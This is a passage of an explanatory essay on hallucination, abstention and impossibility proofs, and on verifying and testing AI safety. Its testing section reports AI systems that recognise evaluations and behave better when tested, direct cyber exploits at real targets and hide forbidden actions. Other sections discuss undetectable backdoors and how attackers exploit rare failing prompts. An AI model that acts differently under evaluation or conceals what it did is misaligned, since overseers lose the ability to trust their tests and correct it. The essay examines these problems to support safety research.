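In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the 2024 bound on data whose singleton rate they controlled. They took facts about films from the IMDb database, each a list of actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year. They copied some facts many times and others rarely, drew 10,000 statements as training data, and trained simple models that predict each item in the list from the one before it. Such a model can easily attach the cast of one film to the director of another. As the singleton rate rose from 0 to 100%, the share of false statements in the models' output rose almost linearly from about 0 to about 50%.

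The bound subtracts miscalibration, and the models became less calibrated as singletons became more common, so it does not require a 100% hallucination rate even when every fact is a singleton. Miao and Kearns found that the exact relationship between singletons and hallucinations varied widely with the model and the data, so they treat the theorem as a guide to whether the hallucination rate will rise or fall.

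Miao and Kearns then made models less calibrated on purpose by repeating some of the training examples. With the film data, giving extra weight to 312 of 5,000 statements halved the hallucination rate in some cases. They also trained four small language models on 10,000 made-up biographies, which gave details such as birth date, hometown and employer. In the best-known result, 28% of the biographies were singletons, and repeating 5% of the training examples ten times during the last third of training cut T5-Small's hallucination rate by about 40%.

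Much of that drop follows from the change in the data mixture. Ten copies of 500 biographies make 5,000 examples, alongside 9,500 others, so the repeated biographies grow from 5% of the data to about 34%. A model that matched this new mixture would produce everything else, including false statements, 31% less often. Miao and Kearns describe the effect as a shift of confidence toward well-learned facts and away from uncertain ones, but the repetition also makes the model recite the same 500 biographies more often.

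This helps less when a user asks a question. Miao and Kearns also had the models complete prompts such as "[name]'s birthday is". After the repetition began, T5-Small's error rate on these prompts dipped slightly and then leveled off, whereas with ordinary training it kept falling. The 40% drop was in text the model wrote without a prompt.

The result also depends on the type of model. The two GPT-2 models in the study, which share their basic design with most current chatbots, hallucinated more when the repetition came late in training. Early repetition reduced their hallucinations by 8% to 10%, and repeating examples at both stages had no effect.

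Repetition doesn't take much extra computation. Miao and Kearns estimate that one good setting needs 1.5 times the usual computation and reduces hallucinations by up to 38%, while others reach 62% at 2.5 times the computation. They worry more that a model might bring up the repeated facts where they don't belong, and that too much repetition could make it worse at learning rules, such as how to add. For a chatbot that people can ask about anything, declining to answer some questions seems the more promising way to avoid the bound.

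### Why models guess

A test that counts only correct answers rewards guessing, as the pet's birthday example showed. Kalai and colleagues argue that this is a main reason hallucinations survive post-training, because developers use such tests to choose their data, training methods and models. They reviewed ten benchmarks from four popular leaderboards and found that nine give essentially no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has other language models grade replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4 points, while a fair reply with some hallucinations gets 5 or 6.

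In OpenAI's 2025 summary, Kalai and colleagues compare two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions:

| | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Declined | 52% | 1% |

A leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy would put o4-mini first, although it gives nearly three times as many wrong answers.

For the *Nature* article, Kalai and colleagues repeated the comparison and added a condition in which they told the model, in the question, that only correct answers count and that it should guess if unsure. Without that instruction, GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong. With it, the model got 21.8% right and 76.7% wrong, and narrowly beat o4-mini, which got 20.2% right.

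These figures give a rough estimate of what abstention loses and gains. By declining to answer, GPT-5-mini gave up 27% of the correct answers it could have given and avoided 73% of the wrong ones. When it guessed on the questions it otherwise declined, it was right less than one time in ten. Abstaining is a very good trade for a user who would rather have no answer than a wrong one.

### Stating the penalty in the question

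Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks penalize wrong answers and state the penalty in each question. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses L points and declining earns nothing. A guess with probability p of being right earns p − L(1 − p) points on average, which is positive only if p exceeds L/(1 + L). With a penalty of 1, a model should answer if it is more than 50% sure. The threshold rises to 75% with a penalty of 3 and 90% with a penalty of 9. The right penalty depends on the subject, since inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the weight limit of an elevator.

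They tested this with four models on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. They also tried a simple way of reducing hallucinations, in which the model answers twice and then judges whether its two answers agree. If they agree, the system gives the first answer, and otherwise it declines. The table shows average scores without this check and then with it:

| Model | No penalty, nothing stated | Penalty of 1, not stated | No penalty, stated | Penalty of 1, stated |
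|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The first column is ordinary accuracy, which the check lowers for every model. The difference between the first two columns is the share of wrong answers. For GPT-5, the check reduced that share from 44% to 14% and lowered accuracy by 7 points. It reduced the share of wrong answers from 28% to 9% for Gemini 3 Pro, from 47% to 15% for Grok 4, and from 30% to 20% for Claude Opus 4.5. A developer who looks only at accuracy would reject the check, even though it removes about two thirds of the wrong answers for three of these models.

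When the question states the scoring, the check improves every score. The gains in the third column come from picking the better of two answers. With no penalty there is no reason to decline, so Kalai and colleagues used a different prompt there that asks the model to make this choice. The evidence that penalties make abstention worthwhile therefore comes from the other columns, and the second column shows that the check helps under a penalty even if the model isn't told about the penalty.

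Stating the penalty helps separately from the check, because models can adjust their answers to it. Without the check, GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 when the question mentioned the penalty, and Grok 4's rose from 0.02 to 0.22. But the models did not adjust enough at stated penalties of 3 and 9, where all four scored below zero without the check and would have done better to decline every question.

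Kalai and colleagues concede that people rarely state a penalty for mistakes when they use a chatbot. So even a model that adjusts well to stated penalties needs a way to estimate how much a mistake would matter to the person asking.

### How many right answers abstention discards

A better scoring rule gives developers a reason to make models decline to answer, but a model can decline the right questions only if it can tell its correct answers from its mistakes. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) argue that models are not good enough at this. They distinguish calibration from discrimination, which is the ability of a confidence score to separate right answers from wrong ones. For example, a forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, because the forecast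 is the same on wet and dry days.

The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Suppose a model's right answers have scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, and its wrong answers have scores of 0.6 and 0.3. The right answer has the higher score in five of the six possible pairings, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. A useless score has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect one has 1.

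Yona and colleagues simulated 25,000 answers, of which 25% were wrong. They chose overlapping confidence scores for right and wrong answers, to resemble the scores that Nakkiran and colleagues had measured, and then adjusted them until they were almost perfectly calibrated. The AUROC was 0.71. They then had the simulated model decline whenever its confidence fell below a threshold, and raised the threshold until only 5% of the questions got a wrong answer. This discarded 52% of the right answers. The cost is lower if discrimination is better:

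| AUROC | Right answers discarded to cut errors from 25% to 5% |
|---|---|
| 0.71 | 52% |
| 0.85 | about 28% |
| 0.95 or more | less than 5% |

In published tests on realistic factual questions, most AUROC values lie between 0.70 and 0.85. GPT-4 reached at most 0.79 on medical questions, and GPT-4o-mini reached 0.68 to 0.72 when writing biographies. Yona and colleagues know of no method that reaches 0.95 on questions that require a lot of knowledge.

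The 5% in this simulation is a share of all questions, including those the model declines. At an AUROC of 0.71, the model answers 36% of the questions correctly and 5% incorrectly, so about one in eight of the answers it gives is still wrong. Under the same assumptions, cutting errors to 5% of the answers given would require discarding about 97% of the right answers. Such an extreme figure depends heavily on how the simulation treats the few most confident answers, but it shows how many right answers can be lost to a strict requirement.

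The SimpleQA experiment suggests that moderate improvements lose fewer right answers than in the simulation. The consistency check removed 68% of GPT-5's wrong answers and 14% of its right ones, whereas the simulated model would have to discard about 38% of its right answers to remove the same share of errors. As a confidence score with only two values, the check has an AUROC of (1 + 0.68 − 0.14)/2 = 0.77, well within the published range. But GPT-5 still answers 14% of the questions wrongly after the check, and the last errors are the hardest to remove. Yona and colleagues recommend plotting the whole trade-off, because neither a single result nor the AUROC shows how many right answers a model would lose to reach a given error rate.

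The simulation also shows why the theorem about birthdays doesn't determine the price. Declining to guess a birthday that the training data lack gives up almost nothing. Nearly all of the cost comes from facts that the model half knows, where its answer might be right 60% of the time. No theorem says how well a model can separate right from wrong answers about these. Yona and colleagues only conjecture that a high AUROC is out of reach. (Imamura's proof that no program can abstain on exactly the undecidable questions concerns mathematics, and has little bearing on half-remembered dates.)

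Yona and colleagues have evidence for their conjecture. Models sometimes give the same wrong answer with high internal confidence, and classifiers that detect truth from a model's internal states often fail on new kinds of question. In another study, models trained to confess their misbehavior learned to confess to deliberate violations but not to hallucinations, presumably because they had no sign that anything was wrong. Other researchers think that models do represent what is true and that better methods will extract it. Yona and colleagues doubt that this holds for every obscure fact but acknowledge that such methods could ease the trade-off.

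### Expressing doubt

Yona and colleagues suggest a way to keep the uncertain answers. They define a hallucination as a confident error, so a wrong answer that the model presents as a guess doesn't count. If a model has 100 answers that are each 60% likely to be right, withholding them all avoids about 40 errors but loses about 60 right answers. The model can keep those right answers by giving all 100 with a suitable warning.

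The warnings must vary with the model's actual uncertainty, since adding "I may be wrong" to every answer doesn't help the user tell which answers are less reliable. Yona and colleagues use three steps to measure how well the warnings match the uncertainty.

1. Ask the model the same question many times. Its confidence in an answer is 1 minus the share of the other replies that contradict it.
2. Estimate how likely a reader would think the answer is to be true, judging only by the wording.
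3. Subtract the average difference between these two numbers from 1.

Suppose a model gives 1921 as a writer's year of birth, and four of ten further replies give another year, so its confidence is 0.6. If it writes "probably 1921" and readers take that to mean 60%, the score is 1. If it writes "She was born in 1921" and readers take that as certain, the score is 0.6. On a version of this measure that weights all confidence levels equally, current models score between 0.5 and 0.7, and a model whose wording was unrelated to its confidence would score 0.5.

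This goal is easier to reach than perfect discrimination because the model only has to report its own uncertainty, which asking the same question repeatedly can reveal. It is also a weaker requirement than the original, since a model that gives the same wrong date every time will state it confidently and still get a perfect score. Yona and colleagues call such cases "honest mistakes" and think only more knowledge can fix them.

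Whether the relaxed requirement is good enough depends on who receives the answer. A historian can use "probably 1921" as a lead and check it. A nurse who gets a dose that is 60% likely to be right must look it up anyway. For a birthday that wasn't in the training data, an accurate warning would be that the date is almost certainly wrong, which is no more useful than declining to answer. Software must either act on an answer or not, so the choice between risking an error and abstaining remains.

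Training models to express doubt is also difficult in practice. They need extra training to do it because most text on the internet is written with confidence, but the questions a model can answer change during that training. If a fixed example teaches it to say "I don't know" to a question it can answer, it learns to express doubt it doesn't have. Post-training also tends to make models overconfident. Yona and colleagues expect some people to object that users prefer decisive answers, and they suggest marking only the doubtful part of a long reply, such as one date or one line of code.

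### Search and other tools

A model that can search the web isn't limited to the facts in its training data. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, the error rate fell by 55% on questions where the model could search and by 35% on questions it had to answer from memory. Search takes time and costs money, but it can supply the missing fact, so the user doesn't have to choose between a guess and no answer.

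Yona and colleagues argue that a model with tools still needs to estimate its own uncertainty accurately. Otherwise, it will search needlessly or fail to search when it should. It also has to choose between a web page and its training when the two conflict. Tests that check only the final answer can miss this weakness until a search fails or returns a bad page. Some facts, including many people's birthdays, are not on the web at all, so even a system with excellent search will sometimes have to decline to answer.

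### Models of late 2026

The best evidence on recent models comes from *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), which introduced a benchmark of 6,000 factual questions from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The benchmark penalizes wrong answers but not declining to answer. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Its hallucination rate is unusual because it divides the number of wrong answers by the number of responses that weren't fully right, rather than by all responses. A model that gets 90 questions right and 10 wrong out of 100 therefore has a hallucination rate of 100%, because it never declined.

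In late 2025, most leading models guessed instead of declining to answer. According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, Gemini 3 Pro had a hallucination rate of 88%, GPT-5.1 had 81% and Grok 4 had 64%. Claude 4.1 Opus had one of the lowest rates but got only 36% of the questions right.

A year later, some models decline to answer far more often. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which Artificial Analysis revised in October 2026, gives Gemini 4 Argon a hallucination rate of 4% and Gemini 4 Carbon a rate of 11%. The revision removed questions that had become too easy, but few models got those wrong, so removing them can't explain much of the drop. Models also score almost the same on public and private questions, which suggests that developers haven't simply trained on the public ones.

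The model with the most right answers, Claude Fable 5.1, behaves quite differently from Gemini 4 Carbon. The published scores are enough to work out how each model's responses divide (the figures are rounded):

| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 59% | 68% |
| Wrong | 5% | 22% |
| Declined or partly right | 37% | 10% |
| Net score | 54 | 46 |

Fable 5.1 therefore has a hallucination rate of about 69%, despite knowing more than any other model on the list.

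The share of right answers Carbon gives up by abstaining depends on how many questions it would get right if it guessed. If it would get 68% right, the same as Fable 5.1, then it gives up about 14% of its right answers and reduces its wrong answers from 32% to 5% of questions. In the simulation by Yona and colleagues, a smaller reduction in wrong answers meant giving up 28% of the right ones, even at an AUROC of 0.85. The trade-off has therefore eased considerably if the 68% assumption holds. If Carbon would get many more questions right than Fable 5.1, it gives up a larger share of its right answers.

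Caution can still leave many questions unanswered. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, but its net score is not among the top three, so it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview from April 2026, gives results for a test of factual knowledge in several languages. The model replied "Unsure" to 55.2% of the questions and got 12.1% wrong, the lowest error rate of the models compared. It got about a third right, so more than a quarter of the answers it gave were wrong.

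Other recent changes are trade-offs between right and wrong answers, or gains in knowledge, with no sign of better discrimination. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Mythos 5.1 declines factual questions less often than Mythos 5. It gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower. Claude Fable 5 took the lead on AA-Omniscience in June, seven points above the previous leader, which Artificial Analysis (2026) attributed mainly to more right answers. This fits the view of Yona and colleagues that most progress has come from adding facts, but the Gemini 4 results are harder to explain that way.

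Developers' own figures can be hard to interpret. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Fortune (*OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, 2026) that OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra gives "barely any details" about its internal hallucination test, not even the number of questions. General rankings don't help either. Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, has the top score, 65, on the overall index in Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, but that score doesn't show how often the model guesses.

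The value of caution also depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. The net score subtracts one point for each wrong answer, and Carbon leads Fable 5.1 by only eight points. With a three-point penalty, Carbon would score about 45 and Fable 5.1 about 2. With a nine-point penalty, Carbon would score about 18 and Fable 5.1 about −130. Fable 5.1 might decline to answer more often if the question stated such a penalty, as the models in the SimpleQA experiment did.

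## Must the safety claim hold for every input?

A system can make up for a wrong answer that loses nine points by getting ten others right, but not for a decision that kills thousands of people. For some safety properties, developers would therefore like a guarantee that covers every input. The best-known impossibility result about such guarantees concerns programs that check other programs.

### Why no program can check every program

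Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that no program can decide in every case whether a given program behaves in a certain way, if some programs behave that way and others don't. For example, no general method can determine whether a program accepts exactly one password, or whether two programs always behave alike. The theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as whether it is under 1,000 lines long, which is easy to check.

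Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues apply this to harm in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016; published in a journal in 2021). They imagine a checker that takes any program and its input and always correctly reports whether running it would harm people.

1. Take any program T and any input I. We would like to know whether T eventually stops on I.
2. Write a new program that first runs T on I, cut off from the outside world, and then does something harmful.
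3. If T stops, the new program does harm. If T runs forever, the new program never reaches its harmful part.
4. The checker's verdict on the new program would therefore reveal whether T stops. Turing proved that no program can determine this for every T and I, so the checker cannot exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues define a superintelligent machine as containable if some control strategy stops it whenever it would do harm and lets it act otherwise. They argue that such a machine could run any program, so the strategy would need the impossible checker.

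This definition has two requirements, and the second is easy to relax. A strategy that blocks every program it cannot prove harmless never lets a harmful one through, but it must also block some harmless programs, much as Imamura's error-free system must abstain on some questions that have answers. How much that matters depends on which harmless programs it blocks, and the theorem doesn't identify them.

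Every checker gets some program wrong, but that program may be one nobody wants to run. Alfonseca and colleagues point out that people run billions of programs without any formal guarantee and are confident, for practical purposes, that opening an application on a phone won't start a nuclear war. They doubt that the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence. That doubt is reasonable, but it comes from how capable the machine would be, not from Rice's theorem, which applies equally to phone applications.

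### Systems built to be checkable

An engineer has to check only the program she intends to use, not every program, and she can design that program to be easy to check. Alfonseca and colleagues mention train scheduling as a safety-critical task for which engineers have used formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets its requirements.

For example, a simplified railway has a stretch of single track with a signal at each end. Each signal is red or green, and the track is empty or occupied, which gives eight states. Four are dangerous: the two in which both signals are green, and the two in which only one signal is green but a train is on the track. The control program starts with both signals red and the track empty. It turns a signal green only if the other is red and the track is empty, and it turns both red as soon as a train enters. From each of the four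 safe states, every step the program allows leads to a safe state, so the system can never reach a dangerous one. The proof covers every sequence of trains, though it assumes that the track sensor works and drivers stop at red signals.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) propose a similar approach to building AI systems in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*. They accept that no program can decide whether an arbitrary AI system is aligned, meaning its outputs always satisfy some stated standard. But if developers start with components that provably have a property and combine them only in ways that preserve it, every system they build will have it too.

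Their main example is halting. Each layer of a neural network does a fixed amount of arithmetic, so a network with finitely many layers always finishes. A language model stops when it reaches its maximum answer length, but an agent that calls the model repeatedly needs a limit of its own, such as a maximum number of steps.

If a system always halts and its inputs have a limited length, one could in principle test it on every input, so its alignment is decidable. Melo and colleagues stress that this doesn't mean the system is aligned. The test is also impractical, because even short inputs have far too many possible values. Melo and colleagues suggest limiting such a check to something like 2⁸⁰ steps, but at a billion steps per second even that would take one computer about 38 million years.

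Their less demanding proposal is a filter. A second program judges each output before it takes effect, and if the judge rejects the output, the system substitutes a default that the judge accepts. This gives a guarantee for every input, and nobody has to understand the network. But the guarantee depends on the judge correctly identifying harmful outputs, and Melo and colleagues concede that defining the judge is the main difficulty. The railway's requirement can be stated in one sentence, but nobody has written a program that recognizes harm to people in general.

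Alfonseca and colleagues reject restricted systems for a different reason. They argue that a superintelligence would take the state of the world as its input, and that people would want it to work on problems such as epidemics and climate change, which are too broad for current verification methods. This may well be true, but it is a judgment about what people will want and what verification can handle, separate from the proof. It could change if verification methods improved or people chose to use AI for narrower problems.

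### Who picks the inputs

When nobody can verify a system, developers may settle for making failures very rare. Suzuki and colleagues' guarantee about hallucinations holds only for prompts drawn from a fixed source. Whether a small probability of failure is reassuring therefore depends on who or what picks the inputs.

Suppose a model gives dangerous instructions in response to one prompt in a billion. If a million people each send it one ordinary prompt, there is about a 0.1% chance that any of them will see the failure. But if an attacker finds one of the failing prompts, he can send it as often as he likes, and the model will fail every time. The risk from attackers therefore depends on how hard the failing prompts are to find, which is affected both by the share of prompts that fail and by any pattern in the failures that helps someone search for them.

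A search can also find failures without anyone intending harm. Suppose a safety filter wrongly accepts one in 100,000 bad plans. It will almost certainly stop an AI system that submits a single bad plan. But if the system generates a million bad plans while pursuing some goal, the filter will accept about ten. If the system then carries out one of those, the filter has hardly reduced the risk. A better planner increases the risk because it can consider more plans.

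The choice between averages and worst cases also affects training. In *Training for Alignment*, Gao and Wolitzky (2026) model a developer who can train an agent in only some situations. The agent follows its training there, and elsewhere it acts on preferences that the training has shifted. In their basic model, the best training over-corrects the agent so that the shift improves its behavior in other situations too. The benefit of this carry-over vanishes if the agent's preferences could take any form, or if the developer judges training by the worst case over a range of possibilities that includes full alignment. Kutasov and colleagues measured a similar carry-over when they trained Claude to give advice, but a developer who wants a guarantee against the worst case can't assume that carry-over will happen.

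### Small changes to images

Researchers have studied the difference between ordinary and hostile inputs most thoroughly in image classification. An adversarial example is an image with a small change, often invisible to people, that makes a classifier mislabel it. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) proves that for some kinds of data, no classifier can avoid them.

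The reason is geometric. For example, a classifier might label a gray image of 100 by 100 pixels "dark" if its average brightness is below 0.5 and "bright" otherwise, where each pixel's brightness ranges from 0 (black) to 1 (white). If every pixel is random, the average of the 10,000 pixels is within 0.01 of 0.5 for more than 99.9% of images. Making every pixel 0.01 brighter therefore changes the label of nearly every dark image to "bright".

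No other way of dividing up these images does much better. Let ε be the size of a change, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixels. In the brightness example, ε is √(10,000 × 0.01²) = 1. For any class to which the classifier assigns at most half of all possible images, the probability that a random member is misclassified, or becomes so after some change of size at most ε, is at least

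1 − U × e^(−πε²) / (2πε).

U measures how concentrated the class is. It equals 1 if the class is spread evenly over all possible images and is larger if the class is packed into a smaller region. With U = 1 and ε = 1, the formula gives 99.3%.

Photographs of cats are not spread evenly over all possible images, most of which look like static. Suppose that across all the images in a class, each pixel uses only half its usual range. Then U is at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, and until ε reaches about 47, the formula gives a negative number, which rules out nothing. A change of that size alters a typical pixel by 0.47, which is not small.

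Shafahi and colleagues call the question in their title "ill-posed" because the answer depends on the data, the strength of the adversary and how one measures a change to the input. They also note that a classifier can escape the theorem if it is allowed to answer "don't know". An adversary could still make the classifier useless by altering images so that it gives that answer. This may be acceptable for a photo album but not for a car that has to recognize a stop sign.

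### Robust classifiers in theory and in practice

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) measured how far apart real image classes are. In CIFAR-10, any two training images from different classes differ by at least 0.212 in some pixel, while the usual tests of robustness change each pixel by at most 0.031. A training image changed this much is still at least 0.181 from every training image of another class. In all four datasets examined, the smallest gap between classes was at least three times the usual change, apart from a handful of duplicate or very noisy images.

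If classes are separated in this way, a perfectly accurate and robust classifier provably exists. It assigns each image to the nearest class, and no change smaller than half the gap can make another class nearer. So for these datasets and these changes, robustness and accuracy don't conflict in principle.

But building this classifier requires knowing where each class lies, even among images that nobody has collected. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) makes the point that the existence of a robust classifier doesn't imply that a learner can find one from data. Human vision shows that robust classifiers exist. Yang and colleagues found that networks trained for robustness did much better on their training images than on new ones, and attributed the gap to the training methods.

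In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) tested the impossibility theorem on photographs of seeds and food and on AI-generated images. The formula above includes their correction to the published exponent. Every class was so concentrated that the formula gave a number below zero. Yet models became easier to fool as image resolution rose, as one would expect if the theorem applied. For one model, the average squared change per pixel enough to fool it on 90% of images fell tenfold between 64 by 64 and 400 by 400 pixels. They leave open whether the cause is the data, the geometry of high-dimensional spaces or the design of the networks.

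In practice, robustness is still far from perfect. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 models trained to resist such changes, published between 2018 and 2024, with ordinary models. The most robust model for CIFAR-10 classified 93.6% of unaltered images correctly, but only 75.3% when a standard set of attacks could change each pixel by up to 0.031. The best ordinary model classified 99.5% of unaltered images correctly, so the most robust model made about thirteen times as many errors on those images.

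Even these figures are upper limits, because a stronger attack could lower them. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness research, reports that Croce and Hein re-tested more than 50 defended models with a standard set of attacks and found most of them more than 10 percentage points less robust than claimed.

No theorem explains these failures, because the only candidate doesn't fit the data. This is a reason not to treat an impossibility proof as the main obstacle to a safety property, or to assume that the property is easy to achieve when the proof doesn't apply.

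### What clean tests can show

When inputs come from ordinary use, a developer can estimate the failure rate by testing. Suppose a system passes all of n independent tests. If its failure rate were p, the chance of this would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives a p of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. The developer can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n.

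| Failure rate to rule out | Clean tests needed | Failures per day at that rate, with a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 1,000 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 1 |

If a single test fails, the developer would need about 4.7 million tests to support a claim that the failure rate is less than one in a million. The true rate may be much lower than the tests can establish, but even after three million tests without a failure, the developer can't tell whether the system never fails or would fail hundreds of times a day.

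The tests also have to be independent. Three million tests made up of 3,000 rewordings of each of 1,000 scenarios may provide little more evidence than 1,000 tests if the model responds to every rewording of a scenario in the same way. In that case the developer can rule out only failure rates above 0.3%.

The 3/n rule also doesn't apply to inputs that an opponent picks. A model can pass millions of random tests and still fail every time on a particular phrase that none of them contained. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone can even hide behavior in a model so well that no practical amount of testing would reveal it.

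### When tests differ from use

The most serious assumption behind the rule is that the tests resemble actual use. A model may behave differently because it recognizes a test. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes how Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% on a measure of misaligned behavior because it had realized it was being tested. Researchers then altered the model's internal activity to make it less likely to notice. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post about the same work, gives a rate of roughly 8% after such a change. More tests of the original kind would have lowered the calculated upper bound without making it more accurate.

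Good behavior may also fail to carry over to new situations. Jack Lindsey works at Anthropic on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), he writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. He reports that Claude and other AI systems have directed cyber exploits at real people and systems and have tried to cover up forbidden actions. Developers can catch some misbehavior by reading a model's written reasoning, but Lindsey expects this to become less effective because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without it.

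Other evidence is more encouraging. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents developed training methods against ten kinds of failure, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer automated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

The two accounts are compatible. Chen and colleagues chose failures that public benchmarks already measure and asked whether training made them less common. Lindsey is concerned with behavior across all the contexts in which people use a model, including ones that no benchmark covers. The results of Chen and colleagues are encouraging for properties where a large reduction in failures is enough. They can't support a claim that a failure will happen less than once in a million uses, since that would take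 millions of tests in realistic conditions.

### Rare errors and single catastrophes

Compare a chatbot that tells people when shops are open with an AI system that operates the gates of a dam above a city.

If the chatbot is wrong once in 1,000 answers, some people waste a trip. They complain, and the developer corrects the data. About 3,000 tests without an error are enough to support the claim that the error rate is no higher than this, and if the tests were unrealistic, complaints will soon reveal it. An opponent gains little by finding a question that the chatbot gets wrong. A proof that some errors will always remain doesn't affect whether the chatbot is worth using.

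The dam is different because the first serious failure may flood the city. A system that makes 1,000 decisions a day for 20 years makes 7.3 million decisions. To keep the chance of a disaster over that time below 1%, it must fail less than about once in 730 million decisions. Showing this by testing alone would take about 2.2 billion tests without a failure, and these would have to include the rare storms in which a mistake is most dangerous. Even then, the calculation would not apply if an opponent found one fatal input.

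Engineers can avoid this problem by not relying on the AI system's judgment. Suppose the dam has ten gates, and the city floods only if more than three are open at once. A small program between the AI system and the motors can block any command that would open a fourth gate. Ten gates have only 1,024 combinations of open and closed, so engineers can check this program completely, as with the railway signals. The limit of three gates then holds for every input to the AI system, including those an opponent chooses, as long as neither the opponent nor the AI system can tamper with the program or the motors. Rice's theorem doesn't rule this out, because engineers don't have to work out what the AI system will do.

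The engineers still have to think of every way the dam could fail. The program above would not stop the AI system from keeping all the gates closed during a storm until water poured over the top, so the engineers would also need a rule that opens gates when the water is high. They can probably write all the necessary rules for a dam. But nobody knows how to write a rule that blocks every catastrophic output and lets the useful ones through for an AI system that gives advice on biology or writes software for others to run. Developers of such systems have to combine partial filters, tests and limits on what the system can do, and hope to find the dangerous inputs before an opponent does.

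## How earlier impossibility proofs in computing fared

The engineers at the dam get around Rice's theorem by checking a small program instead of the AI system. Researchers have gotten around many older impossibility proofs in similar ways, some within a year and others only after decades. Other proofs have changed what institutions do. In October 2026, several famous lower bounds lost the assumptions they depended on. These histories are evidence about how far an impossibility proof should guide research.

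### Perceptrons and three-node networks

A perceptron, the simple neural network that Frank Rosenblatt introduced in the 1950s, multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and outputs 1 if the total exceeds a threshold t, and 0 otherwise. In their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that perceptrons cannot do certain tasks, the best known of which is computing XOR. XOR is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. A perceptron that computes XOR must output 1 when either input alone is 1, so each weight must exceed t. It must also output 0 when both inputs are 0, so t must be at least 0. The two weights together then exceed 2t, which is at least t, so the perceptron outputs 1 when both inputs are 1, although XOR is 0.

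A hidden layer between the inputs and the output removes this limit. One hidden unit turns on when at least one input is on, another turns on when both are on, and the output unit turns on when only the first hidden unit is on. Researchers knew this in 1969 but had no good way to train hidden units. Minsky and Papert judged, without proof, that extending perceptrons to more layers would be "sterile". Many people nevertheless took the book to show that neural networks were a dead end, and most AI research turned to programs that manipulate symbols. In 1986, David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that hidden layers can be trained with backpropagation, which calculates how each weight contributes to the error and is still used to train language models.

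The book was only one reason the field declined. Papert later retold the story as a fairy tale in Daily Papert's *One AI or Many?*. Two sister sciences get on well until Lord DARPA, the US military's research agency, arrives with a fortune. The sister who builds her models from computer programs wants the money for herself, and Minsky and Papert try to kill her rival with a book. If competition for funds made people more willing to believe the broad reading of the theorem, the episode is weaker evidence of the influence of mathematics than it first appears.

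An impossibility proof for multilayer networks soon followed. In 1988, Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that training a network with two hidden units and one output unit is NP-complete. If P ≠ NP, as is widely believed, no fast algorithm can always determine whether some choice of weights fits a given set of labeled examples. Blum and Rivest concluded that a perfect training algorithm would face this difficulty even for simple networks, and they recommended choosing a network and an input encoding suited to the problem.

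Practitioners use much larger networks than an exact fit requires. Fitting the data is easy with as many hidden units as examples. The examples all have different positions along some direction, so the hidden units can place a threshold wherever the label changes, and the output unit can switch its answer at each threshold. That network would only memorize, but it shows that the hardness comes from the limit of two hidden units. In 2016, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained standard image networks to fit 50,000 photographs perfectly, even after replacing every label with a random one. The theorem is still true, but it gave no reason to abandon neural networks.

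### Agreement between computers

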